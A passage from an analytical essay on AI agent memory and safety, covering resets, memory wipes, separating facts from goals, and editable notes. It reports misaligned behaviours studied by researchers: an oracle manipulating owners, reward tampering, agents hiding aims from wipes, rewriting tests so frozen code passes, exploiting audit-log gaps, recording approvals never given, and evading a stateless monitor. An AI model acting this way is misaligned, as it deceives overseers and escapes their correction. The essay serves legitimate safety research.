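The idea of resetting an AI for safety predates language-model agents. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied "oracle AI", a possibly superintelligent system confined to a box and allowed only to answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to their main paper, lists resetting the oracle after each run as one way to limit what it knows. It ranks resetting above running the oracle inside nested virtual machines and above restricting its input. The stated benefit is only that a reset "prevents certain types of long term plans from emerging".

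A reset stops plans that need the oracle to remember how far it has got, but not plans that every fresh copy would work out for itself. People also still remember the oracle's answers after a reset and act on them. The same paper warns that an oracle could steer its owners through what it tells them, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. It also mentions that saved states could be used to preserve an AI's drive rather than remove it, by storing the AI at the peak of its motivation and reloading that version whenever its drive weakens.

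The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a stricter version in which the oracle answers only yes or no and resets after every answer. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) asked whether such an oracle could still smuggle out a dangerous message. He concluded that it might be able to in principle, but that it is unclear whether it could in practice.

### An agent whose objective ends with the episode

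Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, took a different route to the same end. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, which means that it chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. It works in episodes of m steps:

1. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
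2. BoMAI assigns a probability to each of a vast set of world-models, programs that predict the next reply and reward. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that the weight of a world-model ν after history h is w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) · P_ν(h).
3. At the start of episode i it takes the most probable world-model and finds the policy that maximises the expected value of r_(i,0) + … + r_(i,m−1), the rewards of that episode alone.
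4. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability of this is min{1, η · IG}, where IG is how much BoMAI expects to learn from watching the mentor and η is a constant. It falls towards zero as there is less left to learn.
5. If the operator presses the button to leave, any remaining steps earn zero, the episode ends, and only then does the door open.

BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when the rewards for the episode are already fixed. Gaining power in the outside world would therefore not increase the reward it is trying to get.

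BoMAI keeps everything it learns from one episode to the next. The history h covers every earlier episode, and BoMAI's beliefs about the world and the mentor carry over in full. If the operator supplies data on cancer in one episode, BoMAI can use what it learned in all later ones. In the notation used earlier, the memory m keeps growing and only the goal Q expires. Designers of agent memory want this combination, and BoMAI achieves it because it uses the history only as evidence about how the world works. No entry in the history can change the formula in step 3. A language model has no such formula. Its notes and its task arrive as text in the same window, so dividing its work into episodes does not by itself limit its goals to a single episode.

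The safety result also rests on strong assumptions:

- **A sealed room and a sound computer.** No information leaves while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the machine.
- **Prior support.** The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those that BoMAI considers. The obvious way to guarantee this is to include every computable function, which makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice.
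- **Space requirements.** Some world-models make an episode's rewards depend on outside events that BoMAI's own actions in that episode caused. The assumption is that any such model, once it predicts accurately enough, needs more memory than a true model of the world.

The third assumption addresses the risk that BoMAI might come to believe its reward is the number stored in the computer, not the number the operator typed. The two have always matched, so BoMAI cannot learn from experience which one is its reward. If it believed the reward was the stored number, it could expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters that number. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a world-model less initial weight the more memory it uses during an episode, in proportion to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells and β is below 1. They prove that as β approaches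 zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only world-models without this flaw approaches 1.

"Eventually" could be a long time, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about the period before it. For example, BoMAI should learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also offer little evidence for the space assumption beyond the observation that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those built for larger environments used more memory. Even an unambitious BoMAI has reason to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

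### Resets for agents with long-term memory

In a 2025 Redwood Research post, Mallen extended the idea of resets to language-model agents as one way to counter the memetic spread of misaligned values. Mallen suggests making agents "more stateless" by giving them several independent memory banks, running some instances without memory, periodically deleting long-term memory, or limiting context. If the developer keeps training the model during deployment, the equivalent is to return to an earlier checkpoint, which also resets the weights.

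Mallen considers an AI that was not badly misaligned when deployment began but went wrong later through its memory, so its initial state is worth returning to. This premise is more hopeful than that of the work on oracles, where the oracle might be hostile from the first question. If the AI was already badly misaligned when deployment began, a reset returns it to a misaligned state.

The post also proposes a stateless monitor, a copy of the model that checks the agent's actions but cannot read its long-term memory. An aim that spreads through that memory would not reach the monitor. But the monitor may fail to recognise a bad action without the agent's background knowledge, and it takes more compute to run because it can't share the agent's computation. Mallen still lists it among the measures that might remove much of the risk while reducing capability only slightly. That list also includes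 regular audits and asking the model itself to look for problems, but leaves out periodic deletion and separate banks.

### Evidence that a bad history is inherited

Resets can only help if an agent does better with a clean history than with a contaminated one. The inherited-drift experiments by Menon and colleagues test something close to this. Their simulated fund manager has to invest for profit while messages press it to favour the environment. At step t they measured

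GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total,

where "aligned" and "misaligned" are the amounts invested in stocks that serve and oppose the assigned goal. A manager with everything in the right stocks scores 0, one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1, and an 80–20 split scores 0.2.

From a fresh start, the newer models all scored at or near zero. The researchers then gave each model the full history of one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Each model continued from there for 10 steps under the same pressure, with 10 random seeds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered fully.

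Agents seem to recover from drift less reliably when they inherit a longer history. In a variant of the experiment, the agent's instructions were to minimise emissions for a first phase and then return to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and 10 further steps before a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably returned to zero drift within 10 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did so when it lasted 32.

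These results support starting afresh, but they don't quite test a memory wipe. The models inherited a weaker model's full transcript in their context, rather than notes from a memory store. They also inherited its portfolio. In the longer variant, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, and deleting the transcript would have left those holdings in place. The effect also depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues had agents decide the order of patients in a simulated emergency room, using five seeds, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure.

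### How often to wipe

If drift does build up in a memory, the developer has to choose an interval between wipes. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each task plants a lasting aim in memory with probability p, independently of the others, and that the developer wipes the memory every N tasks. The kth task after a wipe begins free of such aims if none of the k − 1 tasks before it planted one, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Averaging over the N tasks, the share that begin under a lasting aim is

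1 − [1 − (1 − p)^N] / (Np).

If one task in a thousand plants an aim, the share is about 0.45% when N is 10, 4.8% when N is 100 and 37% when N is 1,000.

Now let each wipe cost L in relearning, and let each task begun under a lasting aim do harm h. As long as Np is small, the affected share is roughly Np/2, so the average cost per task is about

L/N + hNp/2,

which is lowest at N ≈ √(2L/(hp)). With L = $50, h = $1,000 and p = 0.001, the best interval is 10 tasks, at a cost of about $9.50 per task. Wiping after every task would cost $50 per task, and wiping every 100 tasks would cost about $48. Because of the square root, a rough guess at p is of some use: if the guess is wrong by a factor of 100, the interval is wrong by a factor of 10.

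In the model, dividing work among independent stores also reduces the share of tasks that begin under a lasting aim. If an organisation gets through 1,000 tasks between wipes using one shared store, that share is 37%. If it divides the same tasks evenly among ten stores, each store handles only 100 between wipes, and the share falls to 4.8%. Fifty agents that share a store and each do 20 tasks a day reach N = 1,000 in a day, so even with a nightly wipe the share is 37%.

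### Where the model fails

Some of the simplifications are easy to correct. Relearning probably takes more work after a long interval, because the agent loses more knowledge, and this favours shorter intervals. Harm also varies between tasks. An agent that holds an aim for months before it gets the access to act on it does no harm at first and then perhaps a great deal, so averaging harm across tasks can hide the most important case.

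The change may also happen at a different time than in the model. Ding and colleagues found that the shift in manner had already appeared by their first checkpoint, a tenth of the way into a session, and then declined slightly. If aims behave like this, wiping memory every 100 tasks would help little more than wiping it every 1,000. Mallen's selection argument suggests instead that p rises over time. An agent with a long-run aim would also have a reason to leave copies of it where the wipe won't reach, such as in the code it edits.

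The most serious failure is that the same model may form the same aim again after every wipe. A wipe leaves the weights unchanged, and usually the users, the instructions and the kind of work stay the same too, so aims may not be the rare accidents that the formula assumes. An agent that tends to write overbroad notes, like those Liang and colleagues tested, will write much the same note the next time a user is impatient. If this happens in one task in ten, p is 0.1, and 35% of tasks begin under a lasting aim even with a wipe every 10 tasks. With the same L and h as before, the best interval falls to a single task, which means keeping no memory between tasks.

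In the extreme case, the first task after each wipe always produces the aim. With a wipe every N tasks, the share of tasks that begin under the aim is then (N − 1)/N, or 90% when N is 10. Wiping after every task reduces this share to zero, but the agent would still form the aim during each task and could act on it before the task ended.

A developer can find out which case applies by saving the agent's notes before each wipe and comparing them across several cycles. An aim that appears only once was probably an accident, and the wipe removed it, but an aim that keeps coming back has a cause outside the memory store.

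## Storing facts apart from preferences, goals and plans

Scoping and resetting apply equally to everything in a store. A factual store would instead keep what the agent has learned about the world but not what it was trying to do when it learned it.

### Beliefs and utilities in decision theory

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, gives this idea a precise meaning. It describes a decision-maker by two separate inputs. A probability function P represents what the decision-maker believes, and a utility function U represents how much it values each outcome. The best action a is the one with the highest expected utility,

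EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Since P and U are separate, a designer could save P at the end of a task, erase U, and supply a new U with the next task. There would be no need to save plans, because the agent could work out new ones from its old beliefs and its new utilities. BoMAI, the boxed agent that Cohen and colleagues designed, works much like this, since it keeps its whole history as evidence but maximises only the current episode's reward.

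Suppose an agent must decide whether to ask a user before acting. Let q be the probability that the action is a mistake, D the damage a mistake would do, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user would always catch a mistake, asking is worthwhile when qD > c. With invented numbers, deleting scratch files might have q = 0.01 and D = $20, so the expected damage is 20 cents. If an interruption costs $1, the user is right to tell the agent to stop asking. A $1.2 million payment with a 2% chance of going to the wrong account has an expected damage of $24,000, so the agent should ask. An agent that saved only its beliefs, the values of q, would get both decisions right as long as each task supplied D and c. The note "do not ask for confirmation" records only the decision from one case, without the numbers behind it.

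### Why a language model has no such division

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* compares an agent's memory to the belief state in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The belief state summarises the agent's history and stands in for the true state of the world, which the agent cannot see. The reward function is separate from the belief state, but a language-model agent's memory also holds goals, sometimes by design. According to *From Storage to Experience*, teams of agents can share goals through memory to coordinate their work.

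Moving an agent's goals to a separate file would not stop its stored facts from acting as goals. The model has a single policy, π(a | s, m), and any sentence in the memory m can change the probability of any action a. For example, "The user hates waiting" is worded as a belief, but it may affect the agent's choices in the same way as an order to hurry.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 105 scenarios. In each, an agent sets the parameters of a professional tool, in fields such as healthcare and finance, while its memory describes only the user's private life. In one scenario, the memory records that the user skims novels, and the agent has to choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue. The researchers ran each model with no memory, with neutral memories, and with memories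 that all reflected one trait, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. They measured the share of critical parameters that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, this share was 38% to 83% with the trait memories and 5% to 12% with the neutral ones.

These are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues revised the scenarios to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. They don't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as "quick" in both a memory and a tool setting. With memories that expressed the same trait but shared no words with the tool, the excess drift over neutral memories fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, though only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as susceptible, and in a random sample GPT-5.2 drifted on 42 of 50 flagged tools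 and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make public a code base that was subject to health-privacy law.

The researchers also recorded the internal activations of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, when it was explicitly instructed to show a trait and when it was instructed to show the opposite. They took the difference as a direction. The biased memories contained no instructions, yet they pushed the activations in the same direction. Pushing the activations back restored the correct value in 49 of 66 drifted tool calls. At least in this model, a description of the user and an instruction to the agent work partly through the same internal mechanism.

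### Stores with separate compartments

Developers do build typed stores, which have separate compartments for different kinds of content. One of the most elaborate is Hindsight, which Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, divide into four networks:

- **World:** facts about the outside world, such as "Alice works at Google in Mountain View on the AI team".
- **Experience:** what the agent itself has done, such as recommending Yosemite to Alice for hiking.
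- **Opinion:** the agent's judgments, each with a confidence score, such as "Python is better for data science" at 0.85.
- **Observation:** neutral summaries of a person or thing, drawn from several facts.

The system works in three stages:

1. **Retain.** A language model turns each conversation into two to five self-contained "narrative facts" and assigns each to a network. The software links related memories and adjusts the confidence of any opinion they bear on. Supporting evidence raises it by a fixed step α, weakening evidence lowers it by α, and a contradiction lowers it by 2α.
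2. **Recall.** When a question arrives, the software searches by meaning, by keyword, by links between memories and by date. It merges the results and takes the best ones until they fill a token budget.
3. **Reflect.** The model answers using the recalled memories and a profile of how sceptical, literal and empathetic the agent should be. It may save new opinions as it does so.

Latimer and colleagues designed Hindsight so that people could tell what an agent knows from what it believes. They were not trying to limit goals, and Hindsight has no compartment for goals or plans. At the third stage, memories from all four networks are combined again in a single prompt. A single entry can also mix facts with aims. One of the paper's examples stores a whole discussion about naming a party playlist as one fact, including what Alice wanted and what the group decided.

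*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) describes four layers that differ in how long their contents last. Knowledge lasts until a newer claim replaces it, and the old claim stays on record. Memories of events fade unless reinforced. "Wisdom", meaning lessons about what works, changes only when enough evidence has built up. "Intelligence" is the model's reasoning, which persists only through what it leaves in the other three layers. Roynard objects that existing systems let facts fade as if they were experiences, though a research finding doesn't become less true after 69 days. In a small pilot, the separation improved answers as long as each question reached the right store.

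Roynard's design would do little to limit lasting goals, and might make some harder to remove. "User prefers dark mode" counts as knowledge, so it lasts indefinitely. "When the user asks about UI, check theme preferences first" counts as wisdom. Such a lesson can change freely when it comes from a single episode. It stabilises after three independent sessions support it, and resists modification after ten rounds of consolidation without contradiction. Roynard requires evidence beyond the user's approval, to keep agreeable but mistaken patterns from becoming established. But an overbroad rule about skipping confirmation might well pass this test, because sessions with several impatient users would seem to support it.

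The labels on other stores do not reliably describe their contents. *QUMem* (2026) keeps the fact that a user joined a swimming club apart from the user's preference for supportive classes. But the "fact extraction" prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026) also covers preferences and "Plans and Intentions", and the one in *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) covers career aspirations and future plans. In the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), "knowledge memory" includes rules and procedures as well as facts. Most of the plans in such stores are the user's, and a user's plan to move house is a fact about that user, but a developer who installs a "factual" memory may still end up storing many aims.

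*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes the closest existing design. The system keeps preferences, goals and unresolved decisions in an editable memory, separate from the documents it uses as evidence. But this separation is meant to stop old memories from distorting factual answers, and the goals still carry over from one interaction to the next.

### A rule for keeping facts and dropping aims

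A memory store designed to limit goals would need a different rule, under which facts persist, plans expire when the task ends, and preferences persist only if a person approves them. Suppose a coding agent for an online shop has written eight notes.

| Note | Kind | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The staging database resets every Sunday night. | Fact | Keep until it changes |
| On 3 March the currency update broke the checkout page. | Past episode | Keep |
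| Next: convert the old invoices, then delete the old table. | Plan | Delete when the task ends |
| The user likes short commit messages. | Preference | Keep if the user approves |
| Do not ask before deleting files. | Permission | Delete when the task ends |
| To deploy: merge the branch, wait for the tests, then publish. | Procedure that implies an aim | Keep as a description of how deployment works |
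| When frozen code fails its test, update the test. | Lesson in the form of a standing rule | Keep the episodes behind it, delete the rule |
| The audit log misses changes made between 2:00 and 2:10 a.m. | Fact of most use to someone with a plan | Keep, but show it to a person |

The first four notes are easy to sort. A language model would be most likely to make mistakes on the others, which need rewriting or a judgment about context.

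The deployment note is safe as long as it only explains how to deploy, and whether to deploy depends on the next task. "Publish after every merge" would be different because it also specifies when to act. The note about frozen code resembles those that led agents to cheat in Liang and colleagues' experiments. The record of old repairs could stay, but without the instruction to repeat them.

The audit-log note is harder because its wording doesn't show the agent's aim. An engineer who wants to close the gap needs the same sentence as an agent that wants to act unseen. Knowing which task the agent was doing when it wrote the note would help, since it had good reason to record the gap if it was repairing the log but not if it was correcting a typo.

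A group of facts can also amount to a plan. "The login page is finished", "the password-reset page does not exist" and "data export does not exist" are facts about a code base, but together they form a to-do list. This is harmless and even useful in an ordinary project, but it means that a filter that removes only goal-like wording will miss some plans.

Users' claims raise a similar problem. In an example from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a user insists that discarding belongings is never correct and asks for a method of keeping everything. The paper's benchmark tests whether an agent writes such claims down and relies on them in a later chat, where it cannot see the original conversation. A factual store could safely hold "the user believes that discarding belongings is never correct". Without "the user believes that", the store would record one person's value as a fact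 about the world.

Permissions need the same care. An agent can keep credentials or permission to act after the original interaction, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "authority persistence" and lists as a separate kind of persistence, with a risk qualitatively different from that of memory. Under the rule, the agent may remember that it once had access, but the access ends with the task, like the session-bound permissions described earlier.

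Nobody seems to have tested this rule as a limit on goals. The nearest thing is a design called Anti-Persistence, from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their agent keeps a record of each task τ, what it did e, and the outcome y, so that after task k the memory becomes

M_(k+1) = M_k ∪ {(τ_k, e_k, y_k)}.

The store of rules and strategies, S_k, is always empty. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or works out guidance from them, which it discards after the task. This design succeeded more often than a store of inferred rules in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

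Wang and colleagues were trying to stop errors from spreading, but a limit they point out would also apply to aims. A rule can influence what an agent does, and the agent can then infer the same rule again from the record of its actions. Deleting the rule prevents its direct reuse but doesn't correct the record, so an agent can still pick up an old aim from its own past behaviour, much as the agents in Menon and colleagues' experiments picked up drift from another model's history.

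### When preferences should give way to facts

Having a user approve memories is a weak safeguard if the agent misapplies a preference. A user would probably approve most of the memories in Dabas and colleagues' scenarios, because they describe ordinary habits. So the agent also has to recognise when a legitimate preference should not determine what it does.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested this ability. They describe the typical memory system as one that extracts factual memories M_f and preference memories M_p, retrieves some of each for a request q, and produces the answer

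y = G(q, R_f(q) ∪ R_p(q)).

The two kinds have separate labels in the store, but the model G receives them together.

In three of the benchmark's five tasks, the agent should not let a memory decide the answer. A user's liking for a city shouldn't affect which city the agent names as a country's capital, a taste for concise writing shouldn't lead it to leave required detail out of a team report, and a favourite laptop shouldn't outrank one with better specifications. In one of the other two tasks, the agent should find the user's current preference among older ones, and in the other it should use a preference to personalise its advice.

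Xiang and colleagues tested seven memory systems with two models. On objective questions, every system lowered accuracy, from 49% without memory to between 26 and 36% for Qwen3-8B, and from 74% to between 56 and 63% for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When a preference conflicted with evidence and the whole conversation was in context, Qwen3-8B answered correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 60% for DeepSeek. Results also depended heavily on the memory system. On the same task, DeepSeek scored 83% with one system and less than 1% with another.

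One breakdown of results comes close to testing whether it helps to keep facts and preferences apart. Qwen3-8B answered 70% of the conflict questions correctly when the memory system Mem0 retrieved only the evidence, 36% when it retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting preference, and 6% when it retrieved only the preference. Withholding the preference seems to help, but Mem0 retrieved the evidence alone in just 3% of cases, and those questions may have been easier.

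Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate had mixed results. It raised DeepSeek's score on the conflict questions by 32 points when the whole conversation was in context, but lowered scores on personalised advice by 13 to 21 points in every setting. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered scores by an average of 10 to 28 points.

Dabas and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they told GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each memory and ignore the irrelevant ones, its degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 it had with neutral memories. They also used a smaller model to filter out irrelevant memories before they reached the main model. This removed every biased memory in the 105 scenarios, where private life and work never overlapped. In 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. A memory's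 relevance is not always obvious. For example, knowing that a user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics matters for meal planning because it implies vegetarianism.

A person should approve both the wording of a preference and where it applies, and the software should withhold it everywhere else. A user who likes quick summaries of novels could then keep that preference without the software passing it to the tool that validates a product catalogue.

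### Whether new beliefs can change goals

Even if the sorting worked perfectly, the facts alone might alter what an agent pursues. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that they would:

1. An agent pursues its goals and values through its beliefs about the world.
2. A conclusion is worth remembering only if it might change how the agent acts.
3. Most such conclusions just make the agent more effective, like learning which folder a report belongs in.
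4. Some change what the agent treats as important. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems are people, and apply those values quite differently.
5. It is hard to block beliefs of the fourth kind without also blocking useful ones.

In decision theory, an agent's choices depend on both its beliefs and its values, so a memory store that holds only facts can still change what the agent aims to do. Suppose an agent values helping as many people as possible. If it comes to believe that AI systems are people, the best action may now be to protect other AI systems from deletion, even though its values have not changed. Erasing the agent's aims after each task would not prevent this, because the value comes from training and the belief remains in the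 store, so the agent can derive the same aim again in every session.

The rule offers some protection against Herd's example. "AI systems are people" is a contested judgment rather than an observation, so a strict factual store would leave it out or record only that someone holds this view. Hindsight would presumably file it as an opinion. But the rule would let in the vegetarian's belief, which is true and which anyone can check. An agent might similarly learn that its developer deletes old models, and a factual store that followed the rule could not exclude this as false or as an aim.

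Some changes of this kind are desirable. If the child already cared about animals, the new fact helped the child act on that value. Similarly, a developer might want an agent that cares about users' privacy to act differently once it learns that a log file exposes their addresses. A change is worrying when the developer would reject the new conduct, and the fault then lies at least partly in the trained value, which was vague or wrong before the agent learned the new fact.

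Herd's argument therefore refutes the claim that storing only facts would keep an agent's behaviour fixed, but not the weaker claim that it would stop an old to-do list or an expired permission from steering later work. Those can steer later work only if the aim itself survives. It is not yet known how often ordinary facts shift an agent's priorities, but Herd thinks researchers could already study this in simple text-based environments.

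### The case for writing goals down

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take almost the opposite view of stored goals. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, they argue that agents are safer when their goals are stored as readable text. They have in mind a language model connected to files that list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The surrounding program gives each list its role, so the model uses the beliefs to plan how to satisfy the desires.

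Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with training an agent by reward, which can go wrong. Researchers once rewarded an agent for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. People could simply tell a language agent to stack the bricks. Other agents trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to understand that spare keys are useless once the chests are open. If a language agent formed a dangerous plan, people or a weaker AI could find it in the agent's files.

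Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attach rough numbers to their argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith analysed the risk of catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI through six propositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that such AI will exist, so they use only the last four. Carlsmith gave these probabilities of 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95, which multiply to about 10%. To illustrate their case, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third of the four by a factor of ten and the second by half, which gives 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.05%. With more modest cuts, the result is 1.9%. The reductions are their own judgments, so the calculations illustrate what follows from the argument but add no evidence for it.

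Their case conflicts with the sorting rule less than it seems to, because the rule allows a written goal for the current task, which is Q, the task specification. The disagreement is about whether goals should stay in the files after the task ends, and their argument doesn't require them to.

The main objection is that the underlying model might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model doesn't know its outputs are driving an agent and that its weights don't change during use, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing the plan in the agent's memory, where people could see it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that training a model on longer tasks in effect teaches it that it is the basis of an agent, and that the agent's memory need not be in English. Kirk-Giannini replied that the model would still have to recognise its situation, form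 a plan, and store the plan somewhere it could find again but people could not. He added that readable memory is part of what he and Goldstein mean by a language agent.

Later developments support the reader on the first point. Developers now train models specifically to act as agents, and Anthropic's memory feature explicitly instructs the model to save its progress for later. Today's models therefore don't have to deduce that their notes will steer future actions.

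Two of the experiments also weaken the claim that reading an agent's list of desires reveals what it wants. The memories that Dabas and colleagues used contained no stated goals for the task, yet they worked like instructions. The agents that Liang and colleagues tested confused means with ends when they turned a request for speed into a standing goal. Their notes were in plain English that anyone could have read, but the agents still acted on them.

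## Memory that people can read, edit and delete

When an agent keeps its memory as notes in plain English, a person can correct or delete one bad note and leave the rest, which makes this more selective than a wipe. But it protects people only if someone reads the notes, can tell from their wording what the agent will do with them, and changes the bad ones.

### DeChant's four principles

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) sets out one set of requirements for such a memory. Episodic memory is an agent's record of events it took part in. It helps the agent plan but also makes it less predictable. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbour. When the owner later asks for cookies, the robot tries to borrow sugar too, without understanding that it needs the neighbour's permission to enter the house.

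DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories. Nobody can watch an agent through a long job, so people need its records to find out what it did. The records can be text, images or video. They can also be compressed, as long as the system can summarise them accurately and answer questions such as "what was different this time?"
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories. If an agent builds its plans out of past episodes, deleting an episode takes away material for future plans. Adding one can give the agent an example to follow or a warning.
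3. People should be able to detach the memories from the rest of the system. A user can delete a memory completely only if it sits in one place. Human memories are spread across many regions of the brain, and researchers still have no reliable way to remove information from a model's weights.
4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories, because the record has to stay accurate. If an agent's reward depends on its own report of its performance, it could earn more by altering the record than by doing better work.

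DeChant also points out that an agent's history is easier to control than most information. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but the record of what it did last month may exist only in its own store. An aim it picked up then is part of that history, so deleting the record could remove the aim. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it assumes that no other copy exists.

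### Agents that write their own notes

Current agents routinely break the rule against editing by writing and revising their own notes. This is useful because notes go out of date, and the agent is often the first to discover that a server has moved or a test has changed. An agent that could never revise its notes would keep acting on outdated ones until a person corrected them.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users edit memories easily and keeping the agent from editing them. In most products, the model that performs the tasks also writes the memories.

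A developer can get part of the benefit by keeping a permanent log alongside the working notes, as in the partial rollback described earlier. A person can then compare the agent's current notes with the record of what happened.

Another option is to take decisions about memory away from the working agent. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) argue in *HEAMS*, a set of benchmarks for agent memory, that a separate memory system should govern what gets stored and retrieved. Memories outlast the agent that wrote them, and other agents, including some that the user cannot inspect, may share them. An agent in the middle of a task will also use whatever helps it finish, which makes it a poor judge of what it should remember. The separate system isn't trying to finish the task, though it may well rely on a language model too, so it can still misread a note.

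### Four questions about a memory design

Whether people can inspect a memory depends on more than the file format. Four questions bring out the differences:

| Question | Easier to inspect | Harder to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: what form do the memories take? | Natural language | Numerical vectors or weight changes |
| Retrieval: how does the agent find a memory? | It opens a named file | It searches a space of vectors |
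| Modularity: can people take the memory out? | Yes, it sits in separate files | No, it is mixed into the model |
| Use: how does a memory enter the agent's reasoning? | The agent discusses it in written reasoning | It acts on the model's internal activations and the agent never mentions it |

Claude Code is near the easier end on most of these. Its memories are text files, the agent makes an explicit tool call to write one, and people can edit them freely. It would be sensible for future agents that learn on the job to work the same way, provided that text can hold enough for the job. An early choice of text might also last, because switching to learning through weights would be harder once developers debug their agents by reading notes and have built tools for sharing those notes.

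The question about use is the hardest to settle through design. Dabas and colleagues found in experiments that even ordinary sentences can work partly like hidden instructions, so a readable file doesn't guarantee that the agent will mention the file when it matters.

### One note from writing to deletion

Suppose a coding agent works for an online shop. During a busy sale, it suggests releasing fixes to the checkout page without running the full tests. Dana, the engineer in charge, ignores the suggestion and asks about something else. The agent then saves a note: "Dana approves releasing checkout fixes without the full tests."

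Agents make this kind of mistake often. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86 to 100% appeared as confirmed information. When a proposal had limits on where it applied, OpenJarvis kept those limits in only 4 to 11% of cases. Dana's note has both faults, since it records an approval that was never given and leaves out the sale.

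Dana probably didn't ask for a note. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT histories donated by users. Users had asked for only 4% of these memories, and ChatGPT had saved the rest automatically. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

Software could check the note before saving it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* calls its design Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM, and puts a gate between the agent and the store. Let ΔM be the proposed note and M_core a protected set of core facts. The gate rejects the note if the two contradict each other, which in logical notation is

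ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥.

The gate should stop Dana's note if the core facts include "every release must pass the full tests", but if nobody has written that rule down, the note contradicts nothing and goes into the store. A strict gate also rejects some true updates, such as a user's real change of address, and each check takes time. SSGM is so far a proposed design, with hypotheses for others to test.

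The software could also ask Dana, who would see at once that there had been no approval. People differ on whether they want such questions. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One participant wanted the AI to ask before using a memory, while another cared more about being able to mark entries as outdated or wrong.

A user can avoid constant questions by setting a policy once. Goel and colleagues tested twelve such policies, including a ban on keeping health information, in their prototype memory system, MilaMem. A language model checked each incoming fact against the policy. With this check, MilaMem later recalled at most 16% of the prohibited facts, but it lost 16% of the permitted ones. The benchmarks don't yet test whether a system asks for approval when a user has told it to.

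After the note is stored, the agent may reword it while tidying up. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* illustrates this with a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several rewrites, the memory records that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Dana's note could similarly shrink to "skip the full tests". A version history would show when the wording changed and let Dana roll that note back to an earlier version. Here, though, the first version was already wrong, so Dana would need the original conversation.

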